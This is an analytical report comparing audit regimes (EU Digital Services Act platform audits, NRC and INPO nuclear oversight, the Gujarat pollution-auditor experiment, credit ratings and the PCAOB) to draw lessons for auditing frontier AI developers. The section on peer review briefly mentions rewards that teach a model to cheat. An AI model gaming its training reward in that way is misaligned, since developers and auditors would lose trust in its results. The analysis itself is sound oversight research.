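X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It cited the Commission's ongoing investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would later disagree with FTI. These reasons have some merit, since a company could redo its risk assessment to satisfy its auditor and then have to redo it for the Commission. But a missing document would presumably be a fault under any interpretation of the law.

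X then replaced FTI with BDO, which reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. According to KPMG, all the conclusions BDO did reach were positive or positive with comments. BDO still gave a negative overall opinion because of the investigations, although the Commission's rules require a negative conclusion on at least one duty for such an opinion. The second report doesn't show whether X fixed the faults that FTI had found.

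A company that changes auditors doesn't always get a more lenient one. KPMG audited AliExpress in the first round, but by 2026 its auditor was FTI. AliExpress had rated the risk of fraud on its site as "very low", but FTI found that the company "has not demonstrated" that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products were effective enough.

### Who decides what a vague duty means

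The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content, but doesn't define "frequently". Under Facebook's rule, which became public through EY's audit, suspensions start at seven violations in a year, with a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel calls this surprisingly generous to offenders. Facebook also decided that it handles complaints "without undue delay" if it answers within 72 hours.

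EY used the wording of the law as its audit criteria and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. Holznagel found no place in the Facebook audit where EY explained that a definition from Meta was inadequate.

This can hide a real fault. Platforms must offer at least one recommender option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram offered such an option but didn't save the user's choice. EY didn't mention the problem. It had set no criterion that required the platforms to save the choice, so they couldn't fail the audit on that point.

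Holznagel argues that auditors have to interpret the law themselves, because otherwise they check compliance with the company's version of it. He accepts that auditors would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, and thinks the disagreement would help settle what the law means. His view is a fair reading of Article 37, but the Commission's rules partly contradict it. Under those rules, auditors should base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. If a platform meets a benchmark that the auditor has doubts about, the conclusion should be "positive with comments".

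Applying the same approach to AI developers would be risky. Suppose a law required "appropriate" protection of model weights, and the fictional developer Northmere defined that as one approval per copy. An auditor who considered this dangerously weak could say so in a comment, but Northmere would still receive a positive conclusion.

Auditors can reasonably argue in their defence that they shouldn't be writing the law. Forvis Mazars expected platforms and auditors to share an understanding of the criteria by the second round, in 2025. CCIA Europe (2023), a trade association for technology companies, proposed limiting audits in the first years to duties with a yes-or-no answer and adding the others as regulators and courts clarified them. That would have made the early results more consistent, but it would also have removed systemic risk from those audits, so they would not have included FTI's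 findings against X.

The Commission has since clarified at least one duty. In July 2025 it published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies now compare their own procedures with them, according to Scott and Jahangir. KPMG expects the guidelines to become the main benchmark for auditors. Guidance like this seems better than leaving vague duties out, because a platform can no longer pass by choosing a convenient definition. However, the guidelines came almost two years after the first platforms became subject to the audit rules.

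Until such guidance exists, auditors can treat the same duty differently. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight services' audits on the duty to let users label commercial posts. All eight passed, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour. Auditors also differed on the duty concerning out-of-court dispute settlement before the Commission had published its list of settlement bodies. Zalando's auditor gave no opinion, while others left the duty out of scope or gave a positive conclusion on the grounds that the platform had done what it could.

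### Did the platforms become safer?

On paper, a DSA audit is partly an adequacy audit. The European Commission's rules require the auditor to analyse whether a platform's safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and to compare how the platform dealt with the risks before and after it introduced the safeguards.

Most auditors in the first round checked procedures. Albert reviewed all 19 reports and found that auditors mainly confirmed that platforms had a documented process, had linked each risk to a safeguard and had their paperwork in order. For example, a platform must assess the risks before it launches a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. They didn't name a feature that the company should have assessed. To do so, they would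 have had to decide what counts as critical.

EY went further in its report on YouTube and declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements. EY did inspect YouTube's code and documentation to check that the company had correctly described the main factors in its recommendations, but such a check can't show whether the recommendations lead teenagers to harmful videos.

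KPMG found that 79.5% of the audit procedures in the first round were at least partly substantive, meaning that auditors examined what the platform had done instead of relying only on its internal controls. But much of that evidence came from the platform. Holznagel would like auditors to open test accounts, try to get around the safeguards, and send in large numbers of reports to see how the platform responds, as was done under an earlier German law. The Commission's rules permit these tests but require them only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary.

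The reports therefore contain little evidence on whether systemic risks have fallen. Any auditor would find this hard to measure, because many things besides one platform influence elections and teenagers' mental health. Auditors could more easily test a narrower claim, such as whether a new account with a stated age of 13 receives fewer videos about self-harm after a change to the recommender.

### Audit opinions and the Commission's findings

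It is hard to judge the auditors by comparing their opinions with the Commission's later findings on the same duties, because many auditors give no opinion on a duty once the Commission starts investigating it. In the first round of audits, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok.

They were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Deloitte gave this reason in 2026 for excluding seven matters from its audit of the online shop Shein. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

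The argument would apply to any audit, because someone else may always have evidence that the auditor lacks. An auditor only has to reach reasonable assurance from the evidence it can get, and EY itself wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. The Commission's rules let an auditor withhold a conclusion if it explains why it couldn't reach one, but they don't list an investigation as a reason. Holznagel finds no basis for the practice in Article 37 either. Under this practice, a company facing several investigations gets a less complete audit than one with a clean record.

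The Commission had not formally responded to the practice by December 2025, according to Albert, and auditors were still following it a year later. The preamble to the Commission's rules describes audits as only one of several sources for supervisors, which may explain why the Commission hasn't treated the gaps as urgent.

| Service | Auditor | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| X | FTI, 2024: negative on systemic risk. BDO, 2025: no conclusion on duties under investigation | Fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties; was still investigating systemic risk |
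| TikTok | KPMG, 2024 and 2026: no conclusion on several duties, including protection of minors | Announced a preliminary finding of a breach in November 2026 |
| AliExpress | KPMG, 2024: no conclusion on systemic risk. FTI, 2026: safeguards not shown to be effective enough | Fined AliExpress €550 million in connection with illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY, 2025: no overall opinion | Made preliminary findings involving Meta |

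The European Commission (2026) announcement on TikTok doesn't specify which duties the company breached, so it can't be matched with the gaps in KPMG's audit. On AliExpress, FTI and the Commission seem to agree. But Scott and Jahangir describe the fine as already imposed, so FTI may have known about the Commission's case when it reached its conclusion. None of the four rows clearly shows an auditor approving something the Commission later punished, or finding a breach before the Commission was looking for it. FTI's negative conclusions on X come closest to a useful second opinion, but the Commission had opened its proceedings before FTI reported.

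A negative opinion also has no automatic consequence. In the latest round alone, 19 services received negative overall opinions, while KPMG counted 15 Commission investigations by January 2026, of which two had ended in binding commitments and one in a fine. Scott (2025) reports in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that the Commission and national regulators did use the first round of risk assessments and audits to look for the most prominent and recurrent risks. For that purpose, a definition such as Facebook's seven violations a year may be more useful than the auditor's opinion.

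## Nuclear power: inspection and peer review among few operators

Two organisations regularly check every commercial nuclear plant in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, keeps inspectors at each site and publishes their findings. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the plants' owners founded and fund, sends teams that include engineers from other operators and keeps its ratings secret. INPO has only 22 members. Its founders thought an accident at one plant could ruin them all, and some people in AI worry similarly about their own industry.

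### The inspectors who stay

At least two resident inspectors from the NRC work at each operating plant. They can watch a repair or ask an operator about an alarm without waiting for a scheduled visit. Teams from the NRC's regional offices come for specialised inspections. The plant pays fees to the NRC but can't choose its inspectors. The inspectors also don't need a contract with the plant to work there, whereas the embedded assessors at OpenAI need one with the company.

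The NRC grades each finding by its importance for safety, from green (very low) to red (high), and places every reactor in one of five performance categories. In the best category, the operator corrects its own problems under the ordinary inspection programme, which still involves thousands of hours of inspection for each reactor. Reactors in worse categories get more inspection, and the worst category is "Unacceptable Performance". For 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the best category, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). The other five were in the second category because they had one or two problems of low safety significance to resolve, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

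In March 2026 the NRC adopted a leaner programme which, together with other recent and proposed changes, will cut ordinary inspection hours by 38%. In its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the agency argues that plants have improved since 2000 and that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little. Inspectors will also document fewer findings of very low significance and do some inspections remotely.

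### An INPO evaluation

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Member companies now fund most of its budget of about $110 million through dues. Their chief executives sit on its board and choose its president, so the companies INPO evaluates ultimately control it.

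The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, described a typical INPO evaluation around 2010. About a third of the team of around 20 were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other operators for that one evaluation. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and one week writing its report. It might spend another week going through the results with INPO's president.

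On site, the evaluators mostly watch people work. They follow maintenance jobs, put operating crews through emergencies in a simulator and, where possible, observe a start-up or shutdown. They compare what they see with INPO's performance objectives, which often go beyond the law, and they don't write their reports as checklists. Where an NRC inspector might confirm that a crew closed the right valve in time, a visiting shift manager might also notice that the supervisor made every decision and nobody questioned him.

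INPO has since made the process more flexible. The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention*, which includes a chapter by INPO, describes full reviews by 18 to 25 people that alternate with smaller visits. Each plant has one or the other about every two years. A smaller visit can start with a core team of four, and INPO adds people if the plant has been doing badly. Between visits, INPO staff check each plant's operating data for early signs of decline.

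INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. They know the work better than most career inspectors could, and they bring good ideas back to their own plants. They may also be too lenient with a plant whose engineers will soon evaluate their own, though the permanent staff on each team should limit this.

INPO rates every plant from 1 to 5. The meanings below come mainly from INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), and the shares and consequences from the oil spill commission.

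| Rating | What it means | Share of sites, about 2010 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | About 40% | None |
| 2 | Strong leadership, little complacency, very reliable equipment | 40% to 50% | None |
| 3 or 4 | May include low standards, weak self-criticism and widespread equipment problems | 10% to 15% | More attention from INPO; at 4, the chief executive must explain the result to the others |
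| 5 | The safety margin is substantially reduced | None since the late 1980s | Shutdown |

The team gives the rating to the company's chief executive at a private exit meeting. INPO also holds a conference, usually each November, where its president meets privately with the chief executives and tells them every site's rating. Any chief executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. The commission says the meeting isn't meant to shame anyone, though it is probably uncomfortable for those who have to explain a 4.

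A poor rating can also raise what an operator pays for insurance, because INPO gives its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the operators' collective insurer. INPO can suspend a member that refuses to fix serious problems, which would make it harder for the company to get insurance, but as of 2007 it had never needed to. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, Jim Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, testified in 2010 that INPO had persuaded some companies in its first 15 years to shut down plants or delay start-ups until they fixed particular safety problems.

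### Why the ratings are secret

INPO defends confidentiality mainly by arguing that people at the plants speak frankly only if they trust it to use the information privately and constructively. A supervisor might not admit that his crew sometimes skips a check if the admission could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Confidentiality also lets evaluators tell the chief executive where they suspect trouble may be developing, as they often do at the exit meeting. They could hardly publish such subjective impressions without firmer evidence.

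Because INPO doesn't publish its ratings, people who live near a plant rated 4 don't learn about it from INPO, and researchers can't check whether plants with low ratings go on to have more accidents. Outsiders also can't tell whether most plants get a 1 or a 2 because they are well run or because INPO is generous. INPO says that its standards have risen over the years while the number of plants in the top two categories has stayed about the same. If so, plants have improved, but the public can't check the claim. ICAO at least lets anyone compare the scores of the governments it audits.

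The regulator learns some of what INPO finds. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it must make sure that someone reports this to the NRC. NRC staff can also watch an evaluation if the operator agrees. One of them observed the evaluation of the Point Beach plant and praised the team's preparation in a memo that the NRC later made public (NRC (1991)). Ratings occasionally become public too. In 2021, a union representative at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York told members in a public notice that 20 evaluators had just spent two weeks there and that the site was currently rated 2 (IBEW Local 97 (2021)).

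### Hostages of each other

Nuclear operators pay to have other companies' engineers criticise them, which is unusual in business. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that they accept this because an accident at any plant would harm them all. After another Three Mile Island, the public and the government might turn against all nuclear power, including the best plants, so every operator has a selfish interest in how well the country's worst plant is run. Drawing on more than a hundred interviews, Rees describes an industry that developed its own idea of responsible conduct and pressed its members to live up to it.

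The Price-Anderson Act reinforces this interest by requiring all reactor operators to contribute if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's own liability insurance.

Rees's argument depends on the public blaming the whole industry for an accident, not just the company that caused it. Peer review also works better when companies hardly compete. When Rees was writing, most American utilities had regional monopolies, so a utility could lend its best engineer to a distant plant without losing customers. Finally, peer reviewers need the backing of a regulator that can keep a plant shut, because a chief executive could otherwise ignore an awkward annual meeting.

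The evidence from other industries is clearest on the need for a regulator. From 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. In 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged their mortgage investments, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". The oil spill commission used this case to argue that self-policing can supplement government oversight but can't replace it.

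INPO's record looks good. In the early 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because the NRC was also inspecting the plants throughout, and operators gained experience and earned more money when their reactors kept running.

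### What both systems missed at Davis-Besse

The water in many reactors contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can eat through ordinary steel if it leaks. On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the reactor vessel's lid when they found a cavity beside it. The acid had eaten through more than six inches (about 17 cm) of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed for the purpose, was holding in the reactor's pressure. The US Energy Department's summary, *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, says the workers found the cavity by chance.

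During a refuelling stop in 2000, someone showed a resident inspector a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid. Staff at the plant had seen more than the inspector. According to the working notes of the NRC's investigating task force (2002), several people had helped to clean the lid without raising concerns. A former vice president had watched a video of the lid before cleaning, but didn't watch the one made afterwards until autumn 2001. A problem report from 1996 became one of the ten oldest at the plant before anyone resolved it. The company had also put off making the lid easier to inspect by cutting openings in the structure around it.

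The people who saw the acid had a reason not to worry about it. In 1993 the industry had judged almost exactly this kind of accident unlikely, reasoning that workers would notice a leaking nozzle long before the acid did serious damage. The NRC agreed, according to its brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. Anyone who accepted this reasoning could treat rust on the lid as a cleaning problem. A second inspector who shared the assumption would probably have made the same mistake.

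The NRC also came close to finding the cavity earlier. After cracked nozzles were found at similar reactors, it prepared an order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by 31 December 2001. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the end of March. The NRC shelved the order and let the reactor run until 16 February, according to NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power. Nobody seems to have connected the cracks that worried NRC headquarters with the rust its own inspector had seen two years earlier.

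INPO's peer reviews are harder to judge because its reports are secret. INPO evaluated every plant about every two years, so its teams had almost certainly been to Davis-Besse while the acid was building up. They may have missed it, seen it and thought it harmless, or criticised it in their report. The reviews didn't prevent the corrosion, but outsiders can't tell which part of the system failed.

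FirstEnergy needed the NRC's approval to restart the reactor, which stayed shut for two years. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior NRC managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page. In 2004 GAO, the congressional auditor, still thought the NRC needed to deal with the remaining problems more aggressively and comprehensively.

INPO told every plant to discuss the case with all its nuclear managers and supervisors, to regularly assess its own respect for safety, and to resolve any abnormal condition that staff couldn't readily explain. Its evaluation teams then checked whether the plants had complied. From 2003 INPO also sent specialist teams to look for leaks and acid corrosion, and in 2005 it made safety culture the foundation of its performance objectives. By INPO's account, plants began to find damage before anything leaked.

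The instruction about unexplained conditions is probably the most useful, because it doesn't depend on anyone guessing the next accident correctly. In light of it, the NRC's recent cuts look a little risky, because a finding like rust on a lid can seem minor each time and matter only when someone puts several together. The NRC did keep a separate inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems, which two inspectors will carry out every three years (Obadina and Siwy, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*). But at Davis-Besse, even having two resident inspectors there all year wasn't enough.

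### Would peer review work for AI developers?

Frontier AI developers share a reputation to some extent. If a model from one company helped someone carry out a deadly attack, legislators would probably write rules for all developers. But frightened customers can switch to a rival within minutes, so an accident at one developer may bring business to another. Peer pressure also can't influence a company that never joins a peer review program, even though an accident there would hurt the others.

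Competition is the bigger obstacle. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC report, nuclear operators kept sharing safety information after some of them began to compete in the electricity market. This is encouraging, but it's weaker evidence for AI than it seems. Nuclear plants sell the same electricity, and knowing a better way to maintain a pump wins them few customers, whereas an AI developer's training methods are a large part of what makes its product better than a rival's.

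Suppose Northmere, the fictional developer from earlier sections, let an engineer from a competitor spend two weeks with its research staff. She would be very good at spotting a reward that teaches a model to cheat, but she would also learn how Northmere trains its models. Northmere would lose much less by letting her review how it protects its weights. She could try to copy a dummy file with only one approval, ask the engineers how they handle approvals at weekends, and tell them how her own company solved the same problem. Peer review could therefore begin with the security of weights and the sealing of test environments, where companies gain little from keeping better methods secret. Northmere might still hesitate to show a competitor its weak points.

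AI also lacks an equivalent regulator, at least in the United States. A nuclear plant can't operate without the NRC's permission, whereas an American AI developer needs no licence to train or release a model. California's recommended shutdown power isn't law. The White House Accord doesn't require AI executives to hear each other's results, and if they did learn that one of their companies was rated 4, they would have little to threaten it with under the Accord alone. Insurance can't yet put much pressure on developers either. Insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that doesn't cover a risk has no reason to charge more for it. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle these requests.

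INPO deliberately borrows people who will return to an operator within two years, whereas Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how this has gone in other industries. INPO is the best counterexample, but it developed alongside a regulator with its own inspectors at every plant. AI developers could copy INPO's visits and frankness sooner than they could reproduce that outside oversight. If they do, they should also copy the duty to make sure violations reach the regulator, because otherwise a secret rating would mostly protect the company that got it.

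## Who picks and pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

Nuclear plants can't choose their NRC inspectors, but AI developers in Illinois, large platforms in the EU and suppliers seeking the Pentagon's certificate all pick and pay their own auditors. The clearest evidence of how this arrangement affects auditors' honesty comes from a two-year experiment in the state of Gujarat in western India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed who chose the auditors of industrial plants, who paid them and who checked their work.

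### The old system

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat that could pollute heavily had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired a private audit firm, which sent a team for about a day in each of three seasons. The team measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and the firm reported the readings to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The board recertified every team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to abolish the audits because the board wasn't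 acting on them, but failed.

An audit price well below cost would be a useful warning sign in AI too. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their lowest level of assurance costs $300,000 or more, so an insurer should be suspicious of a developer that paid $50,000 for an audit.

### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, describes the differences in its summary, *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*.

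| Question | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A common pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings? | Nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% |
| Did accuracy affect the fee? | No | Yes, in the second year |

Staff from the colleges arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The colleges could not audit these plants, so they weren't competing with the firms they checked. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The bonus did not raise the average payment, which stayed at 45,000 rupees.

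Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors there. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under each system with the plants' actual pollution.

### Reported and true pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found 19%. An auditor can report a reading in that band without measuring anything, and the plant passes without looking suspiciously clean.

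Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the scheme. But the improvement was incomplete, since auditors under the new system still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

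Plants under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The 0.21 estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings, which they had good reasons to think were genuine.

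Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to face a серious penalty even if its auditor reported honestly. Better audits of AI developers may likewise change little where the law has no serious penalty for what the auditors find.

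### A package of four reforms

The four changes worked in combination, but the experiment does not show how much each contributed, because the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some would have worked alone. Paying auditors from a common pool would not stop plants from choosing lenient ones if the choice were still theirs. Without checks, auditors could take higher fees and still invent numbers. Checks alone would be a weak incentive, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients.

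The accuracy bonus started a year after the rest of the new system, which gives some evidence about its separate effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers introduced it for all of these plants at once, so they can't rule out that something else changed at the same time.

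The regulator kept at least part of the package. It issued new guidelines in 2015, and since March of that year its software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state, so neither auditors nor officials decide who audits whom. In an account last updated in 2022, J-PAL says that plants pay a fixed fee and that the regulator adopted the tested reforms, but it doesn't mention whether anyone still repeats the measurements or pays auditors for accuracy. If the regulator dropped those parts, the experiment no longer shows how well the current system works.

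Gujarat was also unusually open to reform. 3ie, a research funder that helped pay for the study, points out that the courts were already monitoring industrial pollution, that plants and auditors agreed the old audits didn't work, and that the board took part in the research from the start. AI developers who have just hired auditors are unlikely to say that the audits don't work.

The repeat measurements are also harder to copy in AI audits than the payment rules. Two teams can measure the same chimney ten days apart and expect similar numbers. At Northmere, the fictional developer from earlier sections, a second team could recheck the approvals for the same 60 copies of the model weights. But if two auditors disagree on whether Northmere's safeguards are adequate, no measurement can settle it, and a bonus for agreeing with the second team would mostly reward guessing what that team will say.

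Duflo and colleagues mention another way to check an auditor, from a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012). Whoever commissions the audit secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. For example, a regulator could have one trusted person at Northmere make five unapproved copies of a dummy file before the auditors arrive. If an auditor then reports perfect compliance, the regulator knows that the auditor either didn't look hard enough or lied.

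### Credit ratings, Enron and the inspection of auditors

The conflict of interest has done far more damage in finance. Before 2008, banks bundled loans into packages and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. Scholl recounts in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an analyst at one agency thought a package didn't deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The US government had certified the agencies, but that didn't help much. Any penalty for an inflated grade would come years later and be too small to threaten the agency, while a strict agency lost business at once.

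Duflo and colleagues cite more systematic evidence from Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen's other clients soon left, but this market punishment came after Enron's investors had already lost their money. Scholl adds that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000.

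After Enron, Congress left companies free to choose and pay their auditors, but it restricted what else an auditor could sell them and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Three former heads of the SEC also wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it didn't.

PCAOB inspectors re-examine some of each firm's audits, much as the colleges did in Gujarat. They inspect the six largest firms every year and the rest at least every three years, and publish a report on the firm each time. They look mainly for audits in which the firm didn't have enough evidence for its opinion, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The accounts in such a case may still be correct.

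This happened in 46% of all audits inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Thomson Reuters, 2025) and *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). At the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports 2025 rates of 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG, but 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, the next two firms. A PCAOB staff report in October found improvement across a broad range of firms, according to *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026).

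CLS Blue Sky Blog questions whether the Big Four improved so much in one year. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%. The PCAOB had published a staff study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement, but it published nothing similar with the new results. The SEC had also cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. Audit firms can challenge a draft report in private before the board approves it. The blog acknowledges that it is speculating about a confidential process.

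Two facts make the improvement more credible. The PCAOB's acting chair had already announced better preliminary results in 2025, before the new members took office, and the Big Four's rate in 2020 wasn't much higher than it is now. But outsiders can't tell how much of the fall from 20% to 8% reflects better audits. A body that audits AI auditors would have the same problem if the government could replace its leaders and the firms could dispute its findings in secret.

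Even if the lower rates are real, the PCAOB's record doesn't show that inspection makes it safe to let companies choose their auditors. In 2023, two decades after the reform, auditors still hadn't gathered enough evidence in nearly half of the inspected audits.

### The dispute over a market for AI verification

Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, wants governments to license private verifiers of AI systems. As Scholl describes the proposal, the government would set safety standards in terms of outcomes, and developers could choose to have a licensed verifier certify that they meet these standards. Certified developers would get partial protection from some kinds of liability. A verifier whose clients failed to meet the standards could lose its licence. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that this would keep technical facts separate from political choices.

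The plan resembles Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, but under their proposal developers would have to use a private regulator, which could impose meaningful penalties. Scholl considers this difference important because a verifier under Fathom's plan could do little to a bad client except drop it and lose the fees. Supporters of both proposals expect verifiers to compete by improving their methods.

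Scholl replies that licensed verifiers would compete to please developers. Given a choice of two, a developer will prefer the one that is faster, cheaper and content with the legal minimum. In some markets customers would object, because nobody wants to buy a building likely to burn down. But a company that buys an AI model may be glad that the developer spent its time on features rather than safety, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. He also doubts that the facts would stay out of politics, and points to vaccines, which are safe but still politically contested.

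Fathom's plan relies mainly on the threat of revoking a verifier's licence to address this. That threat would work best if bad outcomes were frequent and appeared quickly. But a careless AI verifier, like the rating agencies, could collect fees for years before a catastrophe exposed it, and a regulator with only three qualified verifiers would hesitate to close one.

A better reply is that buyers will pay for a good reputation. In a separate paper, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even under Gujarat's old system. They also think reputation matters more when there are few auditors, as there would be in AI verification. But they add that in recent American history, even very concentrated markets have failed to keep reports reliable without oversight.

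Others would change how evaluators are paid. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay them from a common pool. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. This would help, but the developer must also give up the choice of evaluator, or evaluators will still worry about being invited back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both of California's new laws on auditors, told the station that she hears this worry from evaluators.

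Scholl is right that a market in which developers choose their verifier is likely to reward leniency. Having the state assign verifiers, as California's officials have recommended considering, would remove that incentive. Scholl objects that random assignment would also destroy the competition that was supposed to drive innovation, because a verifier with better methods wouldn't win more clients. Random assignment does end competition for clients, but the auditors in Gujarat could still compete on accuracy, and the most accurate half earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter. A regulator could also give more assignments to AI verifiers that find more of the faults it has planted.

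### Three auditors and six developers

In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were working in Gujarat, so the researchers could easily assign them at random. As an invented example, frontier AI might have three qualified auditors (Alder, Birch and Cedar) for six developers. Ordinary conflicts of interest could soon rule out 12 of the 18 possible pairings.

| Developer | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Who is left |
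|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northmere | Tested its models this year | No conflict | Employs its former head of security | Birch |
| Developer 2 | Tested its models this year | Helped design its controls | No conflict | Cedar |
| Developer 3 | Tested its models this year | No conflict | No conflict | Birch or Cedar |
| Developer 4 | Tested its models this year | Helped design its controls | Cedar's owner holds shares in it | Nobody |
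| Developer 5 | No conflict | Has a contract to test its next model | Cedar's owner is its largest supplier | Alder |
| Developer 6 | No conflict | Has received an offer from it to buy the firm | Cedar's owner advises it on strategy | Alder |

The random draw decides only who audits Developer 3. Four developers can work out in advance who will audit them, and Developer 4 can't have an auditor.

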